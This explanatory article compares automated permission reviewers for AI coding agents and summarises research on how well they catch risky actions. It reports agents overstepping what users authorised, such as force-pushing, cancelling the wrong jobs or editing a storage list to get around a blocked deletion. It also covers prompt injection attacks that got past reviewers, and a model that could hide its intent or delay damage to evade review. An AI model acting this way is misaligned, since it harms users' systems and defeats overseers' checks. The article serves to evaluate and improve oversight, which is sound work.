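The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions Claude has taken. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so Claude can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also withholds the results of Claude's actions, which could contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some relevant facts. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and Claude cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found that ID in a list of jobs or made it up.

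Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes it as a separate Codex agent that judges boundary requests and a few other actions that need approval. It can read the results of earlier actions, which gives it more facts than Anthropic's classifier has but also exposes it to more hostile text. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
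|---|---|---|
| What skips review | File reads and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already allows |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results |
| What the agent gets after a denial | A reason, often just the name of the rule | A reason, and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround |
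| When the agent stops or a person takes over | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, permission prompts return | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

Auto mode can also approve a command and limit it at the same time. Claude lists the sites a sandboxed command needs to contact. The classifier reviews the list along with the command, and approval opens only those sites, and only for that command.

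Users can override a denial in either product, within limits. In Claude Code, the user has to name the specific action, such as a force-push to a particular branch (which overwrites the branch's shared history), and the approval normally covers only that action. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer reviews the action again and can still deny it.

Anthropic originally ended an unattended run after too many blocked actions, but now Claude keeps working without the blocked action. This avoids losing a night's work, but it gives a misdirected agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent making five attempts would have a 61% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier tends to give the same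 result for variations on one action.

### What the companies' own tests found

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the boundary requests in a sample of OpenAI's own work from March 2026. Users had approved these requests, but people approve so readily that the reviewer may have been correct to withhold approval for some of the other 0.9%.

Real work contains too few dangerous actions to measure a catch rate, so OpenAI used synthetic ones. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help, for example by weakening a security setting. Among actions caused by prompt injection, it caught 99.3% of those that would run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the missed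 actions because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

Even at these rates, most denials would be false blocks. Suppose one boundary request in a thousand is harmful, and the reviewer catches 90.3% of those and wrongly denies 0.9% of the rest. Only about one denial in 11 would be correct. A security analyst would soon stop trusting an alarm that was wrong this often, but here the agent handles most false blocks by trying something else. If a person does have to look at a denied request, it has about a 9% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.1% for boundary requests overall, which gives the person more reason to pay attention.

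Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but lets more overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the classifier, so it may do worse on new ones. And the set leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

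In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

In later tests, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and others that Anthropic never saw.

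Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because the models differed so much without one. Attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%, which is clearer evidence that an automated reviewer helps.

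A high number of denials is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of sessions included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's figure could therefore occur even if none of its agents had tried anything dangerous.

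### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring actual harm. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Auto mode sessions had less harm at every severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data.

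Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random, and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes a Gusto engineer who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when changing production infrastructure. If many users do the same, sessions with manual approval would contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier were equally good at preventing it.

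The analysis could also understate the benefit. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default. If sessions in auto mode are also longer, they give the agent more chances to do damage.

Using only flagged sessions can also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when harm is equally common in both. Suppose users run the same number of sessions in each mode, and 50 sessions in each involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions, harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if a dangerous command still triggers a flag after the classifier has blocked it. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

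Anthropic could measure how much harm auto mode prevents by randomly assigning it to some willing users and comparing the harm in all their sessions with the harm in all sessions of the willing users who didn't get it.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine infrastructure work. Claude had to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on shared computers, restart faulty services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they could match, and whether they involved test or production systems.

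The researchers decided in advance what each request authorised. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises cancelling one job, but not the similarly named jobs around it. Everything ran in isolated containers with imitation commands, so mistakes did no damage.

Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a reported miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

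| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits account for part of the miss rate. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the storage contents. Auto mode allows such edits without review because developers can check them later with tools such as Git. In many companies, removing a line from a local list wouldn't delete the stored file, so these edits may matter less in practice than in the benchmark. They would matter where software uses the list to decide what should exist, and staging would help there.

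Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70%, compared with 17% in Anthropic's test. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the tests required different kinds of judgment. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Cancelling job 4819 looks no more alarming than cancelling job 4812. To recognise the mistake, the classifier would need to be told whose job it was, and that information is often in search results it can't read.

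The classifier was better at stopping broad actions than precise ones. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request could match many, though the mix of tasks explains some of the difference. It was also stricter in production settings, but much of the extra blocking fell on authorised actions. It blocked 35% of these, up from 9%, while its miss rate for unauthorised actions fell only from 88% to 75%.

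Overall, Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks turned off. The difference is four tasks out of 128, and Ji and colleagues ran each task only once in each mode, so it could easily be due to chance.

The labels seem reliable enough. A Claude model judged each action against the researchers' list, and a person who checked 50 of the judgments agreed with 44. It is less certain that the results still apply, because they describe one Claude model and the classifier as it was in April 2026. Some of Anthropic's current rules closely match these mistakes, such as one that blocks changes to a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. The test also didn't include human reviewers. A user who knows which jobs are theirs could easily beat the classifier, but only if they read the prompt.

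### Judging a command by its effects

Some dangers aren't visible in the command. Suppose a user asks an agent to rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. What this deletes depends on the Makefile, a file in the project. In one project it might remove old build files, and in another the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the command has to give the same answer in both cases, so one of the answers will be wrong.

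In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers present Caper, a system that runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It works as follows:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container the agent is working in.
2. It runs the command there with no network access and records what the command does. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys.
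4. A separate model reads the report, the user's request and the conversation, then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

This is reduced-authority execution with an automated reviewer at the end.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the agent's command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

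Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request carelessly causes harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 19.7% with no reviewer, and 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. The 14.8% was for auto mode, which ran inside Claude Code, while Caper ran in SABER's own software. Caper's rate inside Claude Code was 10.0%, which is the fairer figure to compare with auto mode's. Caper and auto mode both used an OpenAI model, so the results don't show how well auto mode does with the model Anthropic normally uses.

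Caper also made the agent decline or stop to ask more often. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% with no reviewer.

A second benchmark shows more clearly why observing effects helps. It has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

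| What Caper's reviewer had besides the conversation | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| A model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| A report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a tool's effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them. But the reviewer could not tell from the predictions whether a tool was safe, so it also blocked most of the harmless tools. Observed effects let it distinguish harmful tools from harmless ones. A person reading a permission prompt is in the same position as the reviewer with no report, and could prevent much of this harm only by also refusing a lot of useful work.

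Who judged the effects also mattered. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage. On the same benchmark, 35.3% of dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, and in most of those the agent never went back to an earlier snapshot. However, the test was automated, so no user reviewed the staged changes.

The automated checks add little delay. The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command, and the reviewer typically takes about three seconds. People took 16 seconds to judge even a short description.

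Caper's main limitation is that it can judge only effects inside the container. In actual use, it couldn't rehearse most of the AmPermBench tasks, because cancelling a job on a shared cluster means contacting another machine, and once that machine acts, restoring a snapshot won't bring the job back. A malicious tool could also detect the sandbox and delay the damage, or spread it over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included such attacks. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it would also miss the file edits that went unreviewed in AmPermBench.

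Wu and colleagues didn't test Codex's Auto-review because most of the harm in their benchmarks occurs inside the workspace, where Codex's actions don't trigger a review. This gap in review matters outside benchmarks too, since most of the harm in the public reports of file misuse also stayed inside the project.

### Are people indispensable?

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of these decisions however good the models become. Much of their case is that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what determines whether an action is acceptable, and a more capable model still can't know what the user never said. OpenAI found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and what the user intended, but they can only judge from the evidence they have.

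AmPermBench supports this argument, since the classifier often lacked the facts it needed to tell the right target from the wrong one. But a person can supply those facts without approving every action. If an agent asks at the start which jobs belong to the user, one answer can settle dozens of later decisions. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for ambiguities before the agent starts work. Auto mode, by contrast, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

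They also object that using one model to guard another is circular, because an attacker who can mislead the agent may mislead the reviewer in the same way. OpenAI's testers found ways to get Auto-review to approve commands it should have refused. Designers can reduce this risk, as Anthropic does by keeping hostile content away from the classifier. Li and colleagues' study of hijacked agents found that people are easy to mislead too, so the objection is a good reason to limit what any reviewer can approve but only a weak reason to prefer a human one.

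Wang and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a limit set directly by a person is more reliable than a model's guess about what that person wants. A rule that an agent may read only the project folder applies the same way every time. This is a reason to have people choose the sandbox's limits, but not to have them approve each command. How people state a limit also matters. The classifier enforces instructions such as "don't push", but it can lose them when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must hold.

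Their evidence from industry is already out of date. As of April 2026, none of the 21 products they counted relied on a model to check actions against the user's request. Auto mode and Auto-review now both do something close to this, and auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code. But companies' choices, before or after this change, aren't strong evidence of whether human approval is safer than automated review.

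Anthropic's Cat Wu, quoted by Willison, argues instead that for prompt injection and data theft, the risks with auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The trial with 1,053 testers supports the general claim for clearly dangerous commands. But when a change could take down a system, a company can ask someone who knows that system to spend ten minutes on it, rather than relying on an average reviewer.

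The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Wang and colleagues concede that current approval systems don't work well and want models to help people make decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep ways for a person to step in. The two sides still disagree mostly about how many decisions people should make, and at what stage.

### Hidden intent and production systems

OpenAI cautions that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intent. Such a model could write a boundary request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. A human reviewer wouldn't solve this, because they would see the same harmless-looking request. OpenAI also recommends other monitoring, such as reading the model's reasoning for signs of its intent. Limits on reach also help, because a credential that can't change the live database protects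 it whatever the model intends.

Auto mode is the default, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Some of its customers also keep control of anything that reaches other people. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but checks the code reviews Claude writes for colleagues before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

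Users can enforce choices like these with a rule that makes Claude Code ask before certain commands, even in auto mode. But the rule matches the command as written, so an agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command. For changes to production, it is safer to run the agent without production credentials and have a person make the approved change.
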